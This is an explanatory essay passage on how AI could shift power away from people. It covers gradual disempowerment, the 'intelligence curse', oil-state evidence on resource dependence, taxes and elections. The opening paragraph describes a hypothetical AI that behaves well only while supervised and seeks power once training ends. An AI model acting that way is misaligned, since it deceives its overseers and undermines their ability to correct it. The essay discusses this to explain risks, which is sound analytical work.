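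Training is also a kind of selection, but the developer decides what to reward. A system that openly resists correction would normally score badly, so training should make that behaviour less common. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, are more worried about a system that behaves well only because it expects supervisors to penalise misconduct. It would earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goals that led it to behave this way. In the terms used for firms, it would be accommodating its developer, and it might seek power more openly once it noticed that training was over. This argument is theoretical and concerns future systems, but it explains why good conduct under supervision is weak evidence about an AI system's goals, as it is about a firm's.

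### If institutions stopped needing people

People also have power over institutions because institutions depend on them. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this dependence helps keep institutions serving human interests, and that AI could remove it. People could gradually lose influence even if no AI system were hostile or sought power, and nobody decided to take that influence away. Companies might replace staff with AI because it was cheaper, and governments might rely more on taxes from AI because wages had fallen.

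Drago and Laine (2025) argue similarly in *The Intelligence Curse* that if AI became the main source of production, states and companies would no longer need ordinary people's work and would have less reason to invest in them. The title refers to the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often have worse governments because their rulers can live off the resource.

AI might change the balance of power by changing who pays taxes. Income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, mostly from people's wages. If AI did most of the work, a few companies and their owners might pay most of the tax. They could coordinate more easily than millions of workers, who can rarely agree to withhold their labour, and each would matter enough to bargain alone. Meanwhile, the government would depend less on people without wages, and they would depend more on government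 payments.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth went with less democracy. One of his explanations was that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce dictatorship.

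Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If so, the evidence fits resource dependence theory quite well, because oil frees a government from depending on its taxpayers only once the government controls the income.

The outcome also seems to depend on a country's institutions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. Kuwait taxes its citizens very little but gives them free health care and many government jobs. Foreign workers do most of the work in Kuwait's private sector and get far fewer benefits. The state needs foreign labour, but it can replace almost any individual worker. So being useful does not guarantee good treatment, and a government may look after people whose work it hardly needs,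 perhaps because it wants their loyalty.

Oil is an imperfect comparison for AI. An oil state still needs doctors, teachers, police and soldiers, whereas AI might eventually replace most of them, including the police and soldiers. That would reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil has. But if AI made goods very cheap, even a government that cared only slightly about its citizens could afford to support them well.

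The argument assumes that institutions mostly accommodate people and have not adopted human welfare as a goal. Governments support some people who may never work or pay much tax, such as those with severe disabilities, though their relatives can vote. Foreign aid goes to people who usually can't vote in the country that pays for it. Rich countries typically give well under 1% of their national income, and some of that is meant to buy influence. Governments therefore seem to have some concern for people they don't depend on, but not much.

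Elections also give people power, because a politician needs votes to stay in office whether or not the voters have jobs. But elections work only while officials, courts and armed forces respect the results. A government that no longer needs human soldiers has fewer people who could refuse to help it ignore an election result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is questionable if institutions are deteriorating at the same time, because AI developers need reliable electricity, enforceable contracts and huge investments. A badly governed country might lose the ability to keep improving AI before it stopped needing its people. But it could still buy AI from elsewhere, so this would offer little protection in countries that import the technology.

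Kulveit and colleagues call for stronger human influence over these institutions as well as limits on the influence of AI. Payments from AI profits would help people who had lost their wages but would not by themselves give them influence, because the government could reduce the payments without losing anything it needed. Voting shares in AI companies would give people some control over a resource that governments and companies would still want, as long as courts kept enforcing shareholders' rights.
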